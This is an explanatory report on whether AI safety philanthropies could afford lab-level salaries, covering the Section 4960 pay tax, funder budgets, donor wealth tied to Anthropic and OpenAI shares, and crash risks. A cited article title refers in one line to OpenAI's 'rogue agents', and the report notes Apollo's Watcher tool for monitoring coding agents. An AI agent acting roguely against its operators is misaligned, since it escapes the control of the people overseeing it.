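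Until recently, the tax covered only a charity's five highest-paid employees in the current year and anyone who had been in that group in an earlier year, according to Groom Law Group's *New Guidance on Expanded IRC Section 4960 Excise Tax*. A charity could pay its sixth-highest earner $5 million without owing the tax if that person had never been in the top five. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act extended the tax to potentially all of a charity's employees. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Regulatory Shifts in Section 4960* identifies the provision as section 70416 of Public Law 119-21.

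The change makes a whole team of elite researchers more expensive to fund. Under the old rules, a new charity with ten researchers on $5 million each would have owed $4.2 million in tax in its first year, because only five of them counted. Now it would owe $8.4 million.

The change applies to tax years that begin after 31 December 2025, according to EY (2026). In June 2026, the IRS and the Treasury announced in Notice 2026-36 that they would write matching regulations. They intend to keep two exceptions, for people who work limited hours at the charity and for certain people whose pay comes from other sources. Neither would normally cover a full-time researcher on a charity's payroll. Goodwin (2026) adds that charities may rely on the notice until the proposed regulations appear, and that those regulations should take effect only for tax years that begin after they are final. The details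 could still change, but the extension to all employees is already law.

Resolution's highest salary is $70,000 below the $1 million threshold. This may be a coincidence, but a charity has a reason to stop just short of the threshold, because each dollar of salary above it costs the charity $1.21.

### OpenAI's salaries as a nonprofit

OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit in 2015, paid one top researcher more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing, well before the current bidding for AI researchers. It paid Ian Goodfellow, another well-known researcher, over $800,000 for only part of that year. MIT Technology Review's *AI experts' salaries are topping $1 million*, which draws on a New York Times analysis of the filing, puts OpenAI's total spending at $11 million, including more than $7 million for pay and benefits.

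One person's pay therefore made up about 17% of OpenAI's spending that year. Its donors evidently accepted that, and the board was willing to disclose it in a public filing. Section 4960 didn't exist yet, but the tax on that salary today would be about $189,000, which would hardly have changed the decision.

The precedent is less encouraging for a charity that wants to hire from the top of the market now, because Deitke's annualised pay is about 33 times what OpenAI's best-paid researcher received in 2016. OpenAI also didn't rely on nonprofit pay for long. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business, which could offer employees a share in its growth. Pay was probably only part of the reason, since training large models also takes far more computing than donations had paid for. The business is now a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, according to OpenAI's *Built to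 benefit everyone*.

### What could replace equity

Lab equity discourages people from leaving and gives them a stake in the company's success. A charity can copy the first effect with cash, for example by promising a retention bonus that it pays only if the researcher stays four years.

The tax on pay above $1 million makes a single large bonus more expensive than regular payments. For example, a researcher might have a salary of $600,000 and a bonus of $1.6 million that vests at the end of the fourth year. Section 4960 counts the bonus when it vests, so that year's pay is $2.2 million and the charity owes $252,000. If the charity instead paid $400,000 of the bonus each year, annual pay would be exactly $1 million and the charity would owe no tax. However, a researcher who left after two years would then keep half of the bonus instead of losing all of it. The charity could compromise by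 paying part of the bonus each year and the rest at the end of the fourth. The National Law Review advises charities to review their deferred pay plans for this reason if anyone's pay may approach $1 million.

Deferred pay in the wider sense, where an employee earns money now and receives it later, is less useful to a charity. Under section 457(f) of the tax code, an employee of a tax-exempt organisation generally owes income tax on large deferred sums as soon as they vest, even if the cash arrives years later, so a researcher gains little by waiting. Ordinary retirement plans are taxed more favourably, but the contributions are small. METR matches employees' contributions up to 8% of salary, and Resolution contributes 4% unconditionally, or about $18,000 a year at level 5.

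Cash also can't reproduce the chance of a very large gain. A charity could in theory promise a bonus that rises with a lab's share price, so that a recruit who left Anthropic would still profit if Anthropic did well. This seems like a bad idea for a safety organisation, because its researchers would make money when the company whose risks they study became more valuable, and its donors would owe an unpredictable amount.

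The remaining option is to stop being a charity. In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it would leave its fiscal sponsor (the charity that had housed it) and become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose. Apollo said one reason was growing demand for its research and testing, which would be hard to meet at scale under the old arrangement (Apollo Research, 2026). It also created a separate team to build safety products, including Watcher, which monitors AI agents that write code.

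Apollo can now give its staff shares, and as an independent company it isn't subject to sections 4958 and 4960. But the shares have value only if customers or investors want what Apollo makes. Its maximum salary in San Francisco is about $118,000 lower than METR's maximum for researchers, so a recruit has to decide whether the shares make up the difference. Resolution would find this approach harder to copy, because it plans to publish its proofs about alignment openly, which makes them difficult to sell.

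Donors may also hesitate to fund a for-profit company. A foundation can do so if the money serves a charitable purpose, but it has to do more to show this, and a successful company would enrich its shareholders partly at the donors' expense. Setting up its own company doesn't exempt a charity from the tax on high pay, because section 4960 adds together what an employee receives from the charity and from related organisations, as Mondaq explains. A researcher who received $900,000 from each would be treated as earning $1.8 million.

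For most safety researchers, a charity could replace the equity with cash. Adding $500,000, the low estimate for a year of lab equity, would raise Resolution's level 5 salary to $951,000, and the charity would owe no excise tax. Adding $1.5 million, the high estimate, would raise it to $1.95 million, and the charity would owe about $200,000 in tax. Neither salary would pose an obvious problem under section 4958 if the board had good data on lab pay, so the decision would mainly be the funder's.

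## How many researchers at lab prices could the funders' yearly budgets cover?

Five researchers at $5 million a year each would cost $25 million, or about 2.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Five people on Matt Deitke's annualised pay of $62.5 million would cost $312.5 million, or 31%. In 2024, when the budget was about a sixth as large, the first group would have taken 15% of it and the second 186%. These shares depend heavily on what counts as the budget, and published totals for 2024 differ by a factor of six.

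### Coefficient Giving's budget

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Security includes protecting AI models from theft, and field-building means recruiting and training new people. In September 2026, the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

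These are the best figures for judging affordability because they come from the funder itself and appear to use the same categories in all three years. They don't cover all of Coefficient Giving's spending on catastrophic risks. Biosecurity has a separate budget, which grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in about the first eight months of 2026. The description also doesn't mention AI policy, which has its own team, so total spending on AI may be higher.

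The figure for 2026 is a forecast, and the funder's expectations have changed quickly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time for each dollar granted. That spring, the funder expected to give around $1 billion to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks together. By September, it was on track to give more than that to AI safety alone.

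The forecast is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's total for all causes. Semafor puts that total at $2 billion in 2026, and TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that roughly half of it is a $1 billion allocation to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, but under the forecast AI safety alone would receive more than that, and funding for biosecurity and farm animal welfare is growing too.

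One possible explanation is that the $2 billion counts money paid out during the year, while the AI total counts promised money, some of it spread over two or three years. If so, AI safety grantees would receive well under $1 billion in cash in 2026. Setting aside, say, $300 million for biosecurity, animal welfare and the other causes would leave $700 million.

### Why outside counts differ

Most outside estimates based on Coefficient Giving's public grants database are much lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* found about $46 million in AI safety grants for 2023 and $63.6 million for 2024. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding*, done partway through 2024, counted only technical work and found $28 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do.

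Coefficient Giving's own numbers for technical research are close to these. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), put 2024 commitments to technical safety research projects at roughly $50 million. The March 2026 letter gives $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, when the technical team made more than 200 grants. The outside count for 2023 is also $46 million, by coincidence.

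| Year | Amount | Who counted | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $46 million | Outsiders | AI safety grants in the public database |
| 2024 | $28 million | Outsiders | Technical safety grants in the database, part of the year |
| 2024 | $46 million, or roughly $50 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety research |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | Outsiders | AI safety grants in the public database |
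| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $157 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety research |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | About $400 million | Outsiders | Public grants from two of its funds |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion (forecast) | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building |

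Most of the 2024 gap probably comes from differences in scope. If technical research received $46 million of the $168 million, about $122 million went to security and field-building, and an outsider looking for safety research would have left out much of that.

The database is also incomplete. Berger explains that it generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the funds that the organisation raised or directed in 2024 across all causes. Even if the share were the same for AI safety, removing it would only reduce $168 million to about $143 million, so missing donors can't explain a count of $63.6 million.

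The outside count of $400 million for 2025 is higher than Coefficient Giving's own figure, even though it includes only public grants. It covers all such grants from two funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, so it probably includes AI policy and perhaps some grants that have little to do with AI. Large multi-year grants can also make any of these yearly totals jump, because databases usually list the whole grant under the year it was awarded. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.

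The low spending in 2024 was partly a choice. Berger wrote that it was "too slow" in retrospect, and blamed trouble hiring senior grantmakers and disappointing results from earlier technical grants. He didn't say that Good Ventures had run out of money. The donors could have changed their plans to fund a team of researchers that cost 186% of the 2024 budget.

### The other funders

Other safety funders are much smaller, but together they may give several hundred million dollars in 2026. The figures in the table below come from a public compilation from summer 2026. Some are the funders' own plans, and others are the compiler's guesses.

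| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million | Compiler's estimate from Longview's running total |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Compiler's estimate |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The funder's plan, in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Midpoint of the funder's plan for $20–40 million |
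| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Compiler's estimate |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No recent report | $3 million | Compiler's estimate |

Longview advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the compiler doubled that increase to estimate the full year. This assumes that Longview will move as much in the second half as in the first, which is uncertain because a few large donors can account for so much of the total.

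Spending by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is even harder to predict. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across areas including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. AI safety comes under "AI resilience", which also covers protecting young users and preparing for biological threats. The foundation's past spending offers little guidance, since it disbursed only about $7.6 million in 2024, including a $1 million grant to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley.

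The $250 million estimate could therefore be far too high if "AI safety" means research on controlling advanced models. The foundation also seems unlikely to pay for hiring researchers away from OpenAI, since its wealth depends on the company's success.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also gives to animal welfare and other causes, so some of its planned $100 million may go to those. Jaan Tallinn, an investor, provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly supports academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Its whole budget wouldn't cover one researcher at $5 million.

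The table's figures total about $135 million for 2025 and $753 million for 2026. But $600 million of the 2026 total comes from the two least certain estimates, those for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. Adding these funders' budgets to Coefficient Giving's would also count some money twice, because safety funders give to each other. In 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

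The same post counted only $111.2 million from all sources for 2024, including $10 million from a National Science Foundation programme and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. It used a narrower definition than Coefficient Giving's, so comparing its total with the 2026 figures overstates the field's growth. Even so, philanthropic money for AI safety has multiplied within two years. The calculations below use only Coefficient Giving's budget because its totals are the largest and most reliable.

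### The cost of five hires

The calculation is simple:

Share of budget = number of hires × yearly cost of each hire ÷ yearly budget

The $5 million price is the midpoint of the range the Financial Times reported for senior AI research scientists' total pay in 2025. That range probably skews high, so many senior researchers likely earn less. But $5 million may be a fair price for the most senior safety staff at labs, where people "could earn millions of dollars a year," according to Coefficient Giving's March letter. The two higher prices are $30 million, the bottom of Epoch AI's estimate for superstars, and Deitke's $62.5 million. The table also includes $2 million, the top of the estimated range for an ordinary safety researcher at OpenAI.

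Each percentage is the share of the year's budget that five hires would take. The number in brackets is how many people the funder could pay with its entire budget.

| Yearly pay per person | 2024 ($168 million) | 2025 ($351 million) | 2026 ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 6% (84 people) | 3% (175 people) | 1% (500 people) |
| $5 million | 15% (33 people) | 7% (70 people) | 2.5% (200 people) |
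| $30 million | 89% (5 people) | 43% (11 people) | 15% (33 people) |
| $62.5 million | 186% (2 people) | 89% (5 people) | 31% (16 people) |

The funders' budgets could cover five researchers at $5 million each in every year, although 15% of the 2024 budget would have been a lot to spend on five salaries. At $30 million each, the five would cost $150 million a year, which would have taken nearly all of the 2024 budget and almost half of the 2025 budget. In 2026, a year of those five salaries would cost slightly less than the grant Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, which should pay for dozens of people over several years.

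Deitke's price was unaffordable in 2024, and paying it in 2025 would have left almost nothing for other work. In 2026, Coefficient Giving could pay five people that much for a year and spend less than it committed in August. That would still put nearly a third of the budget into five salaries.

No funder would spend its whole budget this way, so the numbers in brackets are upper limits. Suppose Coefficient Giving spent 10% of its AI safety budget on hires like these. In 2024, that would have paid for three people at $5 million each and nobody at the higher prices. In 2025, it would have paid for seven people at $5 million or one at $30 million. In 2026, it would pay for 20 people at $5 million, three at $30 million or one at $62.5 million.

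The 10% limit is arbitrary, but it gives a better sense of scale than the full budget. A funder could now afford a small group of senior researchers, but to hire a team as expensive as the one Meta assembled in 2025, it would have to give up a large part of its other work.

### Costs beyond salaries

The basic calculation leaves out several costs. The table below shows how they would change the 2026 shares. Each row after the first includes the 21% tax on a charity employee's pay above $1 million, and all rows assume five hires unless otherwise noted.

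| Assumption | $5 million each | $30 million each | $62.5 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | 2.5% | 15% | 31% |
| Tax added | 3% | 18% | 38% |
| Each researcher leads a team of ten | 7% | 23% | 42% |
| Counter-offers double the pay | 6% | 36% | 76% |
| 24 hires instead of five | 14% | 87% | 181% |
| Funder commits four years of pay at once | 12% | 72% | 151% |
| Budget is $700 million | 4% | 26% | 54% |
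| Budget is $450 million | 6% | 40% | 84% |

At the two higher prices, the tax adds about a fifth to the cost. In 2024 it would have raised the cost of five hires at $30 million from 89% of the budget to 107%, and in 2025 it would have had the same effect on five hires at $62.5 million. The 2026 change in the law adds no tax for five people at a single new charity, but it does add tax for a larger group.

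Hiring an elite researcher without also paying for colleagues and computing power would probably be a poor use of money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, including benefits, payroll taxes, offices, travel and computing. The estimate is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has mostly done theoretical work, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments.

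That rule would overstate the overhead on the elite salary itself, because someone who earns $62.5 million doesn't need a hundred times as much office space as someone who earns $625,000. It makes more sense for the people who work under elite researchers. Ten researchers on Resolution's level 5 salary of $451,000 would earn about $4.5 million in total, so the team would cost about $9 million a year with overhead. Five such teams would cost about $45 million.

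At $5 million per leader, the teams would cost more than the leaders, even including the tax on the leaders' pay. With Redwood's ratio instead of the rule of thumb, five leaders and their teams would cost about $104 million, or 10% of the 2026 budget. Work on very large models could need much more computing than this estimate covers. But if the new researcher joined an organisation that already had a team and a computing budget, a funder would pay for little besides the salary and the tax.

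**Counter-offers.** A lab that wanted to keep someone could easily outbid a safety funder. OpenAI's stock awards for 2025 were about $6 billion, six times Coefficient Giving's forecast AI safety budget for 2026. Raising five people's pay from $5 million to $10 million each would cost OpenAI $25 million a year, about 0.4% of those stock awards. A charity that matched the raise would need the same $25 million plus about $5 million in tax. The five hires would then cost roughly 6% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget in total.

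Labs have reasons to limit raises, since a large raise for one employee encourages others to ask for the same. A funder whose bid fails also loses little except staff time. But a funder that promised to match any lab offer would have no control over its costs, so funders would need to set a maximum before negotiating.

Hiring two dozen researchers at $5 million a year each would cost $140 million including tax, or 14% of the 2026 budget. That is plausible now, but it would have taken 83% of the 2024 budget under the current tax rules. At $30 million each, they would take 87% of the 2026 budget and leave very little for anyone else. At Deitke's pay, they would cost $1.8 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving and the other funders in the table are together likely to give to AI safety in 2026.

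*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated before the bidding of summer 2025, estimated what it would cost to run the entire safety teams of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the startup Conjecture as if they were nonprofits. The total was $32 million a year, within a range of $19 million to $54 million. The $32 million figure is about half of what Deitke's package was worth per year. Those teams have since grown and their members have become more expensive, so the estimate doesn't show what hiring them would cost now.

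**Multi-year commitments.** If all four years of a four-year commitment counted toward the first year's spending, five people at $5 million a year each would cost $117 million with tax, still less than the Resolution grant. Five people at $62.5 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion, one and a half times the whole 2026 forecast. Coefficient Giving could reduce the first-year figure by approving one year at a time, but the researchers would then have much less security than at a lab.

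If funders actually paid out closer to $700 million in 2026, each share would be about 43% higher than with a $1 billion budget. A stricter test counts only money for technical research, because an alignment researcher's salary would more naturally come from there than from money for training programmes. Technical research received about 45% of the wider total in 2025. The same share of $1 billion in 2026 would be about $450 million, and five people at $30 million each would take 40% of that, including tax.

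Paying researchers even $5 million each from the technical budget alone would have been difficult in 2024. Five pre-tax salaries at that level total $25 million, which is 54% of the $46 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical research in 2024 and 16% of the $157 million for 2025.

Five researchers at $5 million each would remain affordable in 2026 with any of these costs added. If counter-offers doubled their pay and each had a team of ten, the total would be about $104 million, or 10% of the budget. The funder could afford five hires at $30 million each only if it were willing to make them one of its largest projects. At $62.5 million each, almost any added cost would bring the total to at least 40% of the budget.

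### What smaller funders could pay

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give $30 million in 2026. Five researchers at $5 million each would take 83% of that budget before tax. Five at $30 million each would cost five times the budget, and five at $62.5 million each more than ten times. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the fund's average AI safety grant at $274,000, so even one researcher at $5 million would take as much as about 18 average grants, or 17% of the budget.

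A fund of this size could reasonably help pay for ordinary safety researchers at close to lab rates. One person at $2 million would take 7% of its budget before tax. The fund could contribute part of a larger salary alongside other funders, but the researcher's income would depend on several donors renewing their grants.

If Longview moves $350 million in 2026, its budget will almost exactly match Coefficient Giving's in 2025, and five researchers at $5 million each would take 7% of it. But Longview's donors make many of the final decisions themselves, so it might have to persuade several of them to support the same salary.

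### The comparison people made in 2025

When Meta's offers became public in the summer of 2025, philanthropic budgets looked even smaller than they do in hindsight. Berger had reported roughly $50 million for technical safety research in 2024, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* had counted $63.6 million for AI safety more broadly. Deitke's annualised pay of $62.5 million was higher than the first figure and close to the second, so the largest safety funder seemed unable to afford even one such researcher.

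That conclusion was too strong even then, because Coefficient Giving later reported $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 on a wider definition. But a handful of people at Deitke's pay would still have used almost all of the money. By 2026 the budget had grown enough that one person at $62.5 million would take about 6% of it before tax, and five would take 31%.

Pay at the top may also have risen since 2025. Five people would have taken 89% of the budget in 2025. To take that share again, each would have to cost about $178 million a year, well above the $100 million that Epoch AI suggests might eventually not be enough. The budget could also shrink, since TNW ties the next wave of donations to the value of AI companies, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that existing donors such as Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI too.

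## Will the donors' money last as long as the salaries?

The couple behind Coefficient Giving could fund all of its grants at the 2026 rate for about ten years, even if their investments earned nothing. In late 2025, Dustin Moskovitz had a personal fortune of $11 billion, according to Forbes India. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion more, and they had additional money in donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026, some of it from other donors.

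A four-year salary commitment would take a much smaller share of this wealth than of one year's budget. Five researchers at $5 million a year each would cost $117 million over four years including tax, or 0.6% of $21 billion. Five people on Matt Deitke's annualised pay would cost $1.5 billion, about 7%. The couple could afford either commitment. But most of the expected growth in safety funding would come from newer fortunes, held largely in OpenAI and Anthropic shares.

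### What the law requires of the donors

Good Ventures has to spend its money on charitable purposes. Moskovitz can keep his personal fortune, although he and Cari Tuna have said they want to give away the vast majority of their wealth as quickly as they can. They also signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires that isn't legally binding.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, that stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025. It would be worth about $220 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Because a nonprofit already owns these shares, their value has to serve its charitable mission, which is much wider than AI safety.

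Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that they hold about 1.69 billion shares and that the company's stock market filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, with no set dates or recipients. The founders could give away up to 98% of their shares and still take part in controlling 50.1% of shareholder votes. They can therefore keep the pledge without giving up control of the company, which makes the pledge somewhat easier to believe.

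Anthropic's employees have also pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with $53 billion in shares, according to TechCrunch estimates cited in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee gives and one for each that a newer employee gives, so its contribution shrinks if employees don't follow through.

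| Money | Value | Does it legally have to go to charity? |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | About $10 billion, late 2025 | Yes |
| Moskovitz's personal fortune | $11 billion, late 2025 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $220 billion at the March 2026 valuation | Yes |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | No |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | About $76 billion at roughly $95 a share | Only once the shares change hands |

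None of these donors has a legal duty to spend anything on AI safety. The table leaves out the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has assigned 5% of its shares, worth about $80 billion. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund has no minimum yearly payout and doesn't have to publish tax returns. Its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

### Anthropic's listing

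Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion including options and other rights to shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The first trade, at $111.50, raised the valuation including those rights to about $2 trillion, but the price fell to around $99 later that day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

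The price then ranged between $73.85 and $115.10 in the first seven trading sessions (finanzen.at, *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?*, 2026) and closed at $121.04 on 3 December (finanzen.at, *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week*, 2026). Canelakes (2026) writes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's giving is "only as big as its share price". The co-founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so it was worth about $100 billion at the lowest price and $164 billion on 3 December, all within about two weeks of the listing.

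Most of the holders can't sell yet because of lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell shares for a set time after a listing. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that they have to schedule sales, often at least 60 days in advance. The co-founders can transfer up to 29% of their holdings from about mid-May 2027, or slightly earlier if first-quarter results come out sooner, and the rest by about mid-November 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

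Lock-ups prevent many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. A grantee that wants to hire this winter can't count on much from their donations.

Little of the money seems to have reached charities so far, although press coverage of the listing gives no total. Anthropic has committed $50 million to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation (2026), which will make grants to Bay Area nonprofits through 2027. That money isn't for AI safety. Some employees may have donated without publicity, since Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*.

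### The forecast of $40 billion a year

In September 2026, Alexander Berger told Semafor that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. The number comes from a model that Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published in May. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together had about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

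The asset estimate has held up well. With OpenAI at its March valuation and Anthropic near its listing price, the foundation's stake, the founders' pledge, and the employees' pledges with the company match add up to roughly $400 billion. However, the forecast also depends on both companies listing their shares, and OpenAI hasn't done so.

The 10% spending rate is harder to believe. It would require the OpenAI Foundation to give away about $22 billion a year, but it has planned at least $1 billion for 2026, which is less than 0.5% of its stake. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Ransohoff also has a much higher scenario, close to $100 billion a year, but it assumes valuations will double and donors will spend faster, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents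 runs on a $36m grant*.

These forecasts cover every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. Just 3% of $37 billion would give AI safety about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving's AI safety forecast for 2026. A share that size seems quite possible given how many Anthropic employees care about the subject. But donors who still work at Anthropic may not want to pay to hire away their own colleagues, and Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient Giving. The forecast is too uncertain for a nonprofit director to rely on when signing four-year contracts.

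### If AI valuations fell by 80%

Safety funders and AI labs would both suffer if lab shares lost much of their value. The Next Web points out that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI would then shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger.

Coefficient Giving's current budget is less exposed to an AI crash than the expected new money is. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. They invested early in Anthropic but moved that stake to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025 and has probably grown severalfold since. Facebook's parent company, Meta, is also spending heavily on AI, so its shares would very likely fall in a crash too. If the couple's $21 billion fell by half, it would still cover five years of giving at $2 billion a year, though they might well choose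 to spend less.

More than half of 32 very large listings fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to a study by the financial firm Truist cited in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). An 80% fall would be worse, but funders should be able to keep a four-year promise even in a bad case.

If Anthropic shares fell 80% below the listing price, to $16.60, the co-founders' pledge would be worth about $22 billion. A similar fall at OpenAI would cut its foundation's stake to about $44 billion. At the same 10% spending rate, Ransohoff's $37 billion a year would fall to $7.4 billion.

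Lab pay would fall too, because so much of it is equity. Suppose a group of donors gives $50 million a year from lab shares, and their giving falls to $10 million along with the share price. The table shows how many researchers they could pay at lab rates, before tax and overheads. The split between salary and equity is illustrative.

| | Safety researcher | Senior AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pay before the fall | $400,000 salary + $600,000 equity = $1 million | $1 million salary + $4 million equity = $5 million |
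| Lab pay after the fall | $520,000 | $1.8 million |
| Researchers the donors could pay before | 50 | 10 |
| After, if pay stayed the same | 10 | 2 |
| After, at the new lab rate | 19 | 5 |

If labs paid less, the donors could keep roughly twice as many researchers as they otherwise could, but they would still have to let go of at least half of the original group. The saving is larger for senior researchers because equity makes up more of their pay.

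Even this may be too optimistic. A grantee that had already promised 50 people $1 million a year each would still owe them $50 million a year if pay at Anthropic fell, so it would save money only on new hires or renegotiated contracts. Labs could also limit the fall in pay by issuing larger share awards to keep their best staff. But researchers whose unvested shares had become nearly worthless would have less reason to stay at a lab, and a funder that still had cash could recruit them much more cheaply.

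### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety organisations have lost a large donor before. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made $132 million in grants, including about $32 million for AI safety, before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. These totals come from Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unofficial reference page, and are best treated as approximate.

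Transformer reports that the collapse hurt organisations that had counted on grants the fund had promised but not yet paid. Some recipients who had already been paid faced clawbacks, or demands to return the money to the bankrupt company. People who had left other jobs for work that depended on the fund had to compete for a smaller pool of money.

Open Philanthropy rescued some of the fund's former grantees. In *New roles on my team*, a grantmaker who had joined that autumn recalls soon working full-time on "bailout grants" for them, and returning to more normal work only around late January 2023. The rescue also took up staff time at a funder already short of grantmakers.

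Anthropic is a very different company from FTX, with revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares even if the whole industry collapsed. Cash a charity had already received would then be safe, but pledges and unsold shares held by a charity or donor-advised fund would still be vulnerable.

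A rescue would also be harder after a crash in AI shares than it was in 2022. The gap in AI safety funding then was in the tens of millions of dollars, and Open Philanthropy's main donors had a fortune that didn't depend on FTX. This time the gap could be hundreds of millions a year, and most of the large safety funders would be poorer at the same time.

### Protecting a four-year salary

The simplest protection is to pay the whole grant in advance. A grantee that received $4 million in cash for four years of a $1 million salary could put it in short-term government bonds and ignore the stock market. But the funder couldn't easily recover the money if the research went badly, and couldn't use it for anything else in the meantime.

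The funder could instead set aside all four years' pay in a separate account and release it in yearly instalments, as long as the researcher was still doing the agreed work. This would protect the researcher from a crash only if the instalments didn't depend on the donor's wealth. The conditional part of Resolution's grant, for example, depends on hiring and computing needs, which the grantee can at least influence.

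Fixed-term contracts help the grantee more than the researcher. An organisation with two years of funding can offer a two-year contract and avoid promising salaries it may not have the money to pay. A researcher who gives up unvested shares to take that job bears the risk that the funding won't be renewed, and may reasonably ask for higher pay or a large severance payment.

Reserves can cover a gap while a grantee looks for new donors or reduces its staff. If a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and its donors cut their giving to $2 million a year, a $12 million reserve would cover the $8 million annual shortfall for 18 months without layoffs. Few funders like to see a grantee hold that much idle cash, but it is fairly cheap insurance for an organisation that competes with labs for staff.

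Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the nonprofit Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, but Resolution will start with only one. Having several donors helps only if their wealth comes from different sources. Ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares would offer little more protection from a crash in those shares than one would.

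Coefficient Giving could afford to hire a small group of senior researchers at $5 million a year each and pay the full amount in advance. Researchers hired at Deitke's pay would probably have to accept a promise of payment for the later years.

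## Would higher pay persuade elite researchers to leave the labs?

Higher pay would probably bring over some researchers who already want to work outside a lab but feel they can't afford to. It would be much less likely to persuade people who think their work matters more at a lab. There is little evidence on elite researchers because almost all the famous offers of 2025 came from one company trying to hire from another, though studies of other workers help a little.

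### What researchers weigh besides salary

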